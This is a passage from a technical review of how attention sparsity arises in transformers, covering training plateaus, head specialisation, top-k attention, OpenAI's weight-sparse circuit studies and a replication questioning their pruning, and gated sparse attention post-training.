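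The parity task probably exaggerates the plateaus. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits still can't predict the output better than chance, because the remaining bit flips the answer half the time. In language, attending to one of several useful words usually improves the prediction already.

The researchers then varied the number of input bits and the share of them that mattered. With 8 input bits, the model learned every version. With 16, it struggled most when about half the bits mattered, and with 32 it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless either one bit or all of them mattered. The number of possible patterns may explain this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. When every bit matters, there is only one possible pattern, and the uniform initial weights already match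 it. The hardest patterns in this task are those where about half the bits matter, although the paper's title attributes the difficulty to sparse patterns.

Context length has a separate effect, seen in a task based on cellular automata. Each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state, according to one of 256 rules that the model must infer from the context. The attention pattern stays simple as the number of cells grows, but the initial plateau lengthened. With 512 cells per state, or 8,192 tokens in all, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps.

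Adding a constant to the scores of the correct tokens before the softmax removed the plateaus in both tasks. On a version of the linear map with 8 relevant bits out of 16, the model had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it converged in under 1,000 with this bias. In the cellular automaton task, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. Once the heads attended to the right tokens, the model evidently learned the rest of the computation easily. This intervention requires knowing the correct pattern in advance, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for solving it.

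More heads helped in both tasks, possibly because each head searches for a pattern separately. A model with 128 heads of size 1 could still solve the linear map, although it learned the cellular automata more slowly than one with fewer, larger heads. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with learned mixing across positions, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the automata. The useful patterns in both tasks depend on position, whereas a copying head must find its target by content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-based patterns may behave differently.

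### How heads compete and then specialise

The linear-map results show when heads concentrate but say little about how several heads come to divide the work. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied this with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In their main example it depends on the latest 12 tokens, in three groups of four. If $u_t$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position $t$ and zeros elsewhere, the probabilities for the next token are

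$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3} M_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in I(k)} u_{t-i}\Big),$$

where $I(1)$ covers the latest four tokens, $I(2)$ the four before them and $I(3)$ the four before those. The matrices $M_k$ are random but differ in scale, so that the latest four tokens influence the result most and the farthest four least. A single-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by using one head for each group.

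| Training step | Attention of the three heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform |
| 60 | All three mostly on the latest four tokens, with some weight on the middle four |
| 300 | Two on the latest four, one on the middle four |
| 1,000 | One head on each group |

The heads thus compete for the most useful pattern before they specialise. The model's predictions change in the same order. Yüksel and colleagues trained separate models limited to 4, 8 or 12 tokens and compared their predictions with those of the full model. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model first, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The full model therefore learned to use each group of tokens at about the same time as it learned to attend to them.

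The separation into stages depends on differences in importance between patterns and on small random differences between heads. When all three matrices had the same scale, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. When the attention parameters and value matrices all started at zero, the heads remained identical and learned only the most important pattern.

Yüksel and colleagues explain these stages with a simplified model that uses squared error, a single relevant position per group and scores that depend only on position. If $p$ is one head's row of attention weights, training changes it at the rate

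$$\dot p = \Pi(p)^2\, a, \qquad \Pi(p) = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $a$ measures how well the head's value matrix matches the part of the target that the heads together still miss at that position. The entries of $\Pi(p)$ are the softmax derivatives, which appear twice because they affect both the gradient on the scores and how much the weights change in response. For $n$ equal weights this gives a factor of $1/n^2$, which is 1/144 for 12 tokens and 1/65,536 for 256. When one token has all the weight, $\Pi(p)$ is zero. Under plain gradient descent, a head's attention weights therefore change slowly both when they are spread evenly over all the tokens and when nearly all the weight is on one.

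In this model, identical heads all converge to the most important position, each contributing an equal share of the required output. Small differences between heads can grow exponentially, until one head shifts its attention to the next position. During the shift, its value matrix already contains the new feature, but it still attends partly to the old position, so it adds an unwanted term to the output. The other heads learn the negative of that term and cancel it. Yüksel and colleagues found the same cancellation in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. Someone examining one head during the shift would see content that the model as a whole does not output. The cancellation fades once the shifting head stops attending to the old position.

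The amount of data affects how many stages the model completes. With smaller datasets, early stopping produced models that used only the most important groups. With 600 training sequences, the model still gave little weight to the farthest group after it had begun to overfit. A head may therefore ignore a relevant token because the model had too little training data. However, these stages occurred in one layer over 12 fixed positions. A large model has many more patterns to learn, and it probably learns some of them at the same time.

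### Sparsity in larger models

In larger models, attention averaged over many heads gradually becomes sparser during training. *DSV* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that generates video. For each current token, the researchers take the smallest set of tokens that holds 90 percent of the attention weight. A head's sparsity is the average share of tokens outside that set, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.10.

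The median sparsity across the model's attention blocks rose from 0.81 after 50,000 training iterations to 0.92 after 300,000. Each clip has 4,096 tokens, so the median number holding 90 percent of the attention weight fell from about 780 to about 330. In one block, the heads' average sparsity rose much more, from 0.30 to 0.78. As training converged, the middle blocks became very sparse, while those at the beginning and end stayed denser.

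A fixed local window would have missed most of the important tokens. Only 15.1 percent of them lay within 5 positions of the current token, and 48.5 percent lay more than 10 positions away. This distribution may be specific to video, where the model sees all frames at once and neighbouring tokens contain similar content. The sparsity measure excludes 10 percent of the attention weight, which is spread over more than 3,700 other tokens, so a sparsity of 0.92 does not mean that 92 percent of the attention edges are zero.

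In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter language models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens with equal compute, then tested all of them on the same lengths of text. Models trained on longer sequences had more attention weights close to zero and lower attention entropy.

This does not contradict dispersion, which assumes a fixed limit on the spread of scores, because a model trained on long sequences can learn a wider spread. The models trained on shorter sequences were at a disadvantage in the 8,192-token test because they had never seen such long inputs. But the ordering was the same at 512 tokens, which exceeds only one model's training length.

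Counts of near-zero weights can mislead when the threshold is too high for the number of visible tokens. One of the thresholds was 0.001, but a uniform head with 8,192 visible tokens gives each token a weight of only 0.00012, so it would count as completely sparse in that row. The thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.000001 avoid this problem at the lengths tested, and so does entropy.

More concentrated attention did not always come with better predictions. Perplexity fell from 18.51 at a training length of 256 to 14.51 at 2,048, was 14.52 at 4,096, and rose to 16.30 at 8,192. Muhtar and colleagues suspect that the longest sequences reduced variance too much. Because all runs used equal compute, the runs at 8,192 also had one thirty-second as many training steps as those at 256, which could explain some of the rise.

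Averages hide differences that matter for tracing a circuit. Muhtar and colleagues average entropy over all heads and layers, so a fall in their average could come from every head sharpening a little or a few heads sharpening a lot. Averaging attention patterns across texts causes a different problem, because a head that attends to one token in each text, but at a different position each time, has a nearly uniform average pattern. Baherwani and colleagues calculated entropy from averaged weights in the linear-map task, where this is safe because the relevant positions never change. Where positions do change, the same method could make a sharp copying head look diffuse.

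### Restricting attention from the first step

If training ends with most of the weight on a few tokens, one could restrict attention that way from the start. Ram, Clarkson and colleagues tested whether this helps a model learn in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025). They compared full attention with top-k attention, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and gives all others zero weight, and with fixed patterns that let each token attend only to its neighbours or its own block. In the main comparison, each restricted head attended to five tokens, not counting any extra token visible to all.

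Ram and colleagues trained small encoders, which can attend in both directions, from scratch on eight tasks with 5,000 examples each. One was ListOps, in which the model computes the result of nested operations on lists of digits, with inputs of 500 to 600 tokens. The other seven were formal-language and arithmetic tasks with inputs of 40 tokens.

Top-k attention learned faster on seven of the eight tasks, and every method learned the remaining one very quickly. The reduction in time to reach 95 percent training accuracy ranged from modest on ListOps (121 epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of 167) to large on Even Pairs (6 instead of 53). Fixed patterns gave no consistent gain and often slowed learning. In Even Pairs, for example, the answer depends only on whether the first and last symbols match. Top-k attention can select those two symbols directly, while a narrow window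 cannot reach from one to the other in a single layer. Adding a global token that every other token can attend to made the fixed patterns more capable, but they still did not reliably learn faster than full attention.

Top-k attention kept its advantage on ListOps with different numbers of layers and heads and with the Adam optimiser, but the advantage was mainly in speed. The best accuracy on new ListOps examples was 36.3 percent with top-k attention and 35.1 percent with full attention. On four of the eight tasks, every method stayed near chance on new examples, which means the models had only memorised the training data.

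Ram and colleagues explain the speed with bounds on how strongly the attention output, and through it the loss, can react to a change in the query-key parameters. Let $R$ be the spread of scores in a full row, $R_k$ the spread among the tokens that top-k keeps, and $\Delta$ the gap between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped one. The bound is smaller for top-k attention than for full attention when

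$$2\,e^{R_k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\Delta}\right) < e^{R}.$$

With $R = 5.69$, the average spread in Gemma 2B, the condition holds if $R_k = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, because the left side is about 60 and the right side about 296. It cannot hold when $R$ is 1 or less, since $\Delta$ is never larger than $R$ and the left side is then at least 4. So the theory gives no reason to prefer top-k attention while the scores are still close together, which is when a restriction applied from the first training step takes effect. The condition also requires a clear gap in every row, because $1/\Delta$ grows without limit as two scores near the cutoff approach each other. Ram and colleagues did estimate that the loss is less steep with top-k attention, but they measured this around trained models, and the difference appeared only at some distance from the trained solution.

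Restricting attention to the top $k$ tokens early in training is risky because a token outside the top $k$ has zero weight, so its score gets no gradient. It can return only if changes made for other tokens or examples happen to raise its score. With random scores, a given token has a 12.5 percent chance of being in the top 5 of 40 tokens, but about a 1 percent chance with 500. With short inputs, most edges are therefore used often during training. ListOps, which has the longest inputs, had the smallest reported speedup, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to length.

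The Markov-chain experiment shows that permanently removing low-weight edges too early would remove connections the model later needs. At step 60, the three heads attend mainly to the latest four tokens, so removing all low-weight edges then would cut most of the connections to the other eight relevant tokens. Doing so at step 300 would still cut off the farthest four. These tokens have low weights at those stages only because the model has not yet learned to use them.

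Tan and colleagues start with full attention and train small predictors alongside the main model to estimate each head's scores. Their system switches individual blocks to sparse attention only when their measured sparsity makes this worthwhile, and it still selects tokens separately for each input. They report training throughput up to 3.02 times the baseline without a loss in video quality. Researchers often introduce other kinds of sparsity gradually too. Gao and colleagues remove weights step by step, and Takahashi and colleagues phase in their limit on active channels.

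Ram and colleagues show that waiting to restrict attention isn't always necessary, at least for small models and short inputs. They compare models that use top-k attention throughout training with models that never use it. Training the same language model several times, with the restriction starting at a different step in each run, would show whether starting early saves time or removes edges that the model would later have learned to use.

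## Weight-sparse transformers and the attention inside their circuits

Ram and colleagues limited which tokens a head could read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead made the model's weights sparse and left the softmax unchanged, so any selectivity in its heads comes from training. They released the work in November 2025, and the paper later appeared at ICML 2026. Some of the model's circuits are small enough to draw in full, so one can examine what attention contributes to each. In one circuit a head looks up a single token, and in another a head averages over the whole context.

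### Training with few weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have 8 layers. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by two OpenAI language models. Part of the code uses especially simple and repetitive idioms, which the team hoped would make circuits easier to find in small models.

At each training step, AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, first updates every weight as in ordinary training. The procedure then keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of every matrix, including the embeddings. That fraction starts at one and falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is left at the end of this period.

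A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the gradients and the optimiser's running averages stay dense and so every zeroed weight still gets an update at the next step. If the smallest weight kept in a matrix is 0.02, a zeroed weight is kept when its update takes it past 0.02. A single update has to be enough, because otherwise the weight is reset to zero. Even so, zeroed weights can recover more easily than dropped tokens in top-k attention, whose scores get no gradient.

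Gao and colleagues found that gradually lowering the number of nonzero weights (the L0) helped substantially, but only when they also raised the learning rate as the L0 fell. They tried a smooth penalty on the L0 instead, and it gave slightly higher loss at every sparsity level they tested.

One component is deliberately kept dense. It is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, and it adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current one. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

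### Sparse queries and keys, dense attention

Most of the models have heads of 16 dimensions, compared with 64 in the original transformer. Gao and colleagues chose small heads because, anecdotally, each channel was then more likely to have a single meaning. A top-k function enforces the limit of one active value in four by keeping the largest entries by absolute value, separately for each token's queries, keys and values. The residual stream has no such limit, but its activity still concentrates in fewer channels as the weights become sparser.

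None of these steps puts a zero in the attention pattern, and sparse queries and keys can make the pattern more uniform. If a query and a key each have 4 of their 16 channels active, chosen at random, they share no active channel about 27 percent of the time, and their score is exactly zero. But the exponential of zero is one, so a score of zero is average rather than low. A head whose query is entirely zero gives every visible token the same weight. Removing connections from the QK circuit therefore leads to averaging unless the remaining connections separate the tokens.

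Some of the models have attention sinks, in the form of a learned constant $b$ for each head that enters the denominator of the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than one. Gao and colleagues report that this made the attention circuits cleaner without much effect on the loss.

Most of the models also have no position embeddings, the usual way to give a transformer each token's position. A head that averages can supply this information instead. If one channel is nonzero only at the first token, its average over $n$ tokens falls as $1/n$, which later layers can use as a measure of position. Gao and colleagues found key channels that grow steadily through the context, so that heads attend more to recent tokens.

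### How pruning finds a circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in a piece of Python. For each one, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can perform the task. It learns an on-or-off mask for every node by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data. The target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

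Pruning also adjusts the scale and offset of the model's final scores, and an automated search retunes the pruning settings for every combination of model and task, using 256 runs each time. So each circuit involves a good deal of optimisation after the model has finished training.

A mask applies to a node at every token and in every prompt. Pruning can therefore remove a query channel or a value channel but not a single attention edge. A finished circuit still contains the whole attention pattern of any head it uses, and to explain that pattern someone has to examine the queries and keys by hand. (Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted, which included removing nodes that the algorithm had left in unnecessarily.)

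Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. More training data also lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

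### Looking up one quotation mark

The simplest circuit closes a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the detector, is positive for both kinds. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
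2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the opening mark gets a high score and the head copies its classifier value to the last token. The sign of that value determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

The head uses one query-key channel and one value channel for this. Every token inside the string still has a positive attention weight, but a token whose value is zero adds nothing to the output. As long as the classifier is close to zero on ordinary tokens, all their attention edges can be explained the same way: they carry almost no value. A long string would shrink the copied value without changing its sign, so the answer should stay the same even if the value shrinks a fair amount.

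Gao and colleagues say they are confident of this mechanism on the prompts in their task. Ordinary code is harder, because an earlier string may have opened with the other kind of quotation mark. As described, the detector responds equally to both marks and nothing in the nine edges favours the later one, so the two classifier values would partly cancel. Yet on ordinary code, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, presumably because other parts of the model help. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team is optimistic that one could trace a circuit like this without knowing the task in advance.

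### Averaging brackets over the whole context

In another task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. To do this, the circuit uses an average to estimate how many brackets are open.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value channel that is active at each opening bracket. Its query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so its attention is uniform. If the value is $c$ at an opening bracket and zero at other tokens, and $m$ of the first $i$ tokens are opening brackets, the head's output at token $i$ is

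$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j = \frac{c\,m}{i}.$$

The head writes this to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues label "list depth". Strictly speaking, the formula means the channel measures how common opening brackets have been. This frequency rises with depth because nested lists contain more opening brackets.

A head in layer 4 then turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink. In the simple case where $n$ tokens all have the same score $s$, the total weight on them is

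$$\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s} + e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - s - \ln n}}.$$

This total rises from near zero to near one as $s$ increases past $b - \ln n$. In a flat list, the sink gets almost all the weight and the head writes almost nothing. When the list is nested, most of the weight goes to the tokens instead, and the head writes to a channel that makes the double closing bracket more likely.

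This method's weakness is that the first formula divides the depth by the length of the context. If each opening bracket has a value of 1 and the context has 40 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.025 and a nested list with three gives 0.075, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 120 tokens with no new brackets, its average also falls to 0.025, and the model should mistake it for a flat list.

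Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, before any pruning, and it did fail on long nested lists. They call the effect context dilution. The failures correlated closely with the strength of channel 1249. The circuit also implies the opposite mistake, because an extra opening bracket anywhere in the context should raise the average. When a code comment with unmatched opening brackets was placed before a flat list, the model did output the double bracket.

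Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so the weakness is not unique to sparse models. The dense models may still use a different circuit, because any method that relies on an average would have this problem. Context dilution also differs from dispersion, in which a head's attention becomes less focused as the context grows. The head in layer 2 is unfocused at every length. It always averages in the same way, and a later head applies a fixed threshold to the result.

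One sentence describes every edge of the layer 2 head, and that description correctly predicted two kinds of error. Yet by the measures used so far, the head looks as hard to explain as a head can be, because all its edges are nonzero and its effective number of tokens is close to the maximum. Dense token mixing can evidently be understandable when the head's weights follow a simple rule and its value channel carries a single known quantity. A head with the same attention pattern would be much harder to explain if it averaged a channel with several unrelated meanings.

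Averaging makes one part of the explanation harder, because the size of a value carries information, not only its presence. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every node in their circuits with a switch between two values. This often worked, but it failed for some nodes. A node in the bracket circuit, for example, has three meaningful levels, for tokens outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

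The bracket circuit, as described, is also simpler than the one in the model. Layer 3 contains attention that mostly amplifies the depth signal from layer 2, and Gao and colleagues removed it and rescaled the signal to compensate. To test this simplification, they replaced layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 with a linear function of layer 2's. That raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of what layer 3 adds there is a copy of layer 2's signal. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the omitted attention channels and neurons have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts written for the task.

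### Copying a variable's type in two steps

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. Gao and colleagues believe it uses two heads in sequence. When the code first defines the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as both query and key to find that token, and copies the type forward. This resembles the copying heads in Pythia, where one head marks a token and another finds it by the mark.

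The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. The team did not fully disentangle the computation and offers this as a partial explanation. The bracket circuit could apply one rule to all tokens, but here the second head has to find the right token among many, so its attention pattern depends on what the first head wrote.

### The cost, and bridges to dense models

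Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models can't make full use of them because their nonzero weights are scattered. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which zeros should become nonzero again. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

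The team therefore doesn't expect to train frontier models this way. In their announcement, Gao and colleagues set the goal of a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their largest interpretable models have tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes going beyond that as challenging. Commenting on the announcement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to something like the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, defends the approach as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions really are sparse, but concedes that it comes "at a terrible cost".

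Bridges are the team's attempt to apply sparse circuits to existing dense models. The team trains a sparse model alongside the dense one, with a small bridge between the two residual streams before every attention block and every MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's values to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which maps in the other direction. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

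Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. In the first test, they took a prompt with a double-quoted string and set the sparse model's classifier channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model responded in the expected direction but less strongly.

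These results come from two hand-picked channels in four-layer models, and the team calls them preliminary. The bridges also match only the contents of the residual streams and the final predictions. Training doesn't compare attention patterns, so the two models could match at every bridge and still collect the same information from different tokens.

### A replication that questions the pruning

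In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the method on a smaller scale. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on two billion tokens of simple stories. He then extracted circuits for three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

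The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, but on the question task only two did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, so Drori asked whether they describe what the full model does.

Drori first changed the "he" or "she" task into nonsense, so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, "when leo went to the woods" had to be followed by "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, which Drori found somewhat reassuring. Still, the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created most of that ability itself. Pruning has many possible circuits to choose from, since there are about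 $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000.

He also found that in the original model, the head used for the pronoun task attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes for that head, so its attention is uniform. The circuit still gets the right answer because its only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging them over the whole prompt therefore gives information about the name and little else. The full model could not use uniform attention this way, because the head's other value channels would add content from all the other words.

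Softmax attention makes this kind of error easy. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which makes every score zero and every weight equal. Freezing all of a head's keys at their averages, as Gao and colleagues would, also makes the weights equal, because every token then has the same key and so the same score. A uniform head therefore needs no query or key nodes, while a selective head needs at least one key node and usually a query node too. An algorithm that minimises the number of nodes will tend to replace selective attention with averaging whenever the values alone are enough to produce the answer.

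The bracket circuit also depends on uniform attention, so without other evidence the same doubt would apply to it. It is better supported because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors and then found those errors in the unpruned model. Drori's pronoun circuit would have led to a wrong prediction about the original head's attention.

The circuits could also generalise wrongly. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the gender of the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. He ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. He then tested these circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 81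 percent on these sentences, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits used the opposite-gender rule, which the full model cannot have been using.

Individual nodes also changed roles. One node separates questions from statements in the pruned question circuit, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether that sentence was a question.

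Normalisation may cause part of the trouble. Pruning removes most of what the blocks write to the residual stream, which leaves a shorter vector there, and the final normalisation scales that vector up more than in the full model. This can make a faint signal decisive, and it could also compensate for the dilution in a uniform head. When Drori held the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Their generalisation improved in one model and worsened in another, so fixing the normalisation values is at best a partial solution.

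Drori's experiments differ from the original experiments in ways that could matter. His models are shallower, the text is different, and he ablated to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. One commenter reported that their own team had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that ablating to average values might have given more faithful circuits, although a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes.

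Drori thinks the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, since a search over masks produced the nonsense circuit, and the same search might produce one in a dense model too. But the 16-fold reduction in circuit size was measured using this kind of pruning. If a stricter method had to keep more nodes, the advantage of sparse models could shrink or grow, and Drori suggests measuring it again once such a method exists. One proposal in the comments is to let an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't succeed through a lucky combination of removals.

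Comparisons between studies also need care because "weight-sparse" covers a wide range of sparsity levels. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with 75 percent of their weights at zero for its main comparison. Their share of nonzero weights is 250 times that of the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The paper treats the level of sparsity as one of the factors that may affect claims about circuits.

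### Explaining single weights

Another approach is to examine what each weight does on ordinary text, without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this for four models: one of the sparse Python models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m, which is also dense.

They set each weight to zero in turn and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model is given those places, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They also do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the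 rule does not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75 percent of the effect on both tests and applies to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Passing on one new sample of text | Passing reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
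| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights only. The stricter measure lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models, because most of the apparent successes in dense models depended on the text used in the test. Published summaries give other ranges for the sparse models, with 12 to 31 percent in the paper's abstract and 17 to 35 percent in the version listed at ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. The ICML range matches the single-sample column.

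The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules, and differ by up to about 30 percentage points between the four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried. The ranking of the models whose weights were described was the same with all four. So there is good evidence that single weights are easier to describe in sparse models, but the exact share of weights with a passing rule is uncertain, and on the strict measure it is a minority of the nonzero weights. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight computes.

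The study gives less evidence about attention than its title suggests. The rates come from weights in MLP blocks, and most of the rules test a single token or its immediate neighbour. Such rules can't express information that an attention head has brought from far back in the context, so a weight that depends on it would count as uninterpretable even if its role were simple. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit helps prevent the model from closing a string too early, but whether a string is open can't be determined from the current token alone. The best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is a perfect score. When the rules could look back up to eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83 and passed.

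## Training away attention edges after pretraining

Weight-sparse training leaves every attention edge in place, but another approach removes edges from a pretrained language model and keeps its weights dense. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a switch on every edge and trained the model further, with a penalty for each switch left on. Their 2026 revision covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the open model OLMo-7B (7 billion).

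### Adding two-digit numbers

Their introductory example is a pair of small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Each has four layers with one head per layer, and a vocabulary of 13 tokens: the ten digits, "+", "=" and "?". The researchers trained one model normally and the other with a fixed penalty on attention edges. Both gave correct sums, but their attention patterns looked very different.

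In the ordinary model, information about each digit spreads over all positions, and the attention pattern shows little about how the model adds. The sparse model uses something close to the school method. For a sum like 27 + 58, the units digit of the answer attends to 7 and 8 in the first layer, and the tens digit attends to 2 and 5. In the second layer, the tens digit attends to the carry. For 23 + 45, which has no carry, that last edge is absent.

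To explain the model fully, one has to work out from the queries and keys what opens each switch, as well as identify the open edges. If an edge opens only when there is a carry, its switch already depends on the carry. The edge also affects the result when it stays closed, because the tens digit is then left unchanged.

Both of these models started from random weights, so they illustrate the edge penalty rather than the retraining of an existing model.

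### A gate on every edge

The switch comes from an earlier paper on world models, which predict how a scene will change. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) represents each object in the scene as a token, and the open edges are meant to show which objects affect which at a given moment. For example, two billiard balls should have an edge between them when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart.

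One argument is that ordinary attention weights can't reliably identify which objects matter. If only one object matters, a softmax model can predict well as long as that object's weight is above zero, and nothing in training makes that weight the largest in its row. Discarding all weights below a cutoff may therefore keep irrelevant objects and remove the relevant one.

SPARTAN therefore adds a random gate to each edge. In the notation used so far, with $A_{ij}$ for the softmax weights and $G_{ij}$ for the gate,

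$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The gate is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. The head then outputs

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

so a token whose gate is closed adds exactly nothing to the sum. The expected number of open edges in a head is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|G| = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j),$$

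a smooth quantity that gradient descent can lower. A penalty on the softmax weights themselves would achieve little, since the weights in a row add up to one whatever the model does.

A random draw has no gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation to it, called the Gumbel-softmax trick. This also lets closed edges reopen, because an edge with a 1 percent chance of being open still opens occasionally, and its score gets a gradient, unlike the score of a dropped token in top-k attention.

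The gate is computed from the same queries and keys as the softmax, so it needs no new parameters and pretrained weights can be used without conversion. However, adding a constant to every score in a row changes every gate but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. In a head of size 64, the gate's input $q_i \cdot k_j$ is 8 times the score, so small shifts in the score have a large effect on the gate. The table applies the two formulas to the earlier three-token example.

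| Scores | Softmax weights | Probability that each gate is open | Expected open edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | 0.9997, 0.998, 0.69 | 2.69 |
| 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.04 | 1.94 |
| −1.0, −1.2, −1.9 | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | all below 0.001 | 0.0004 |

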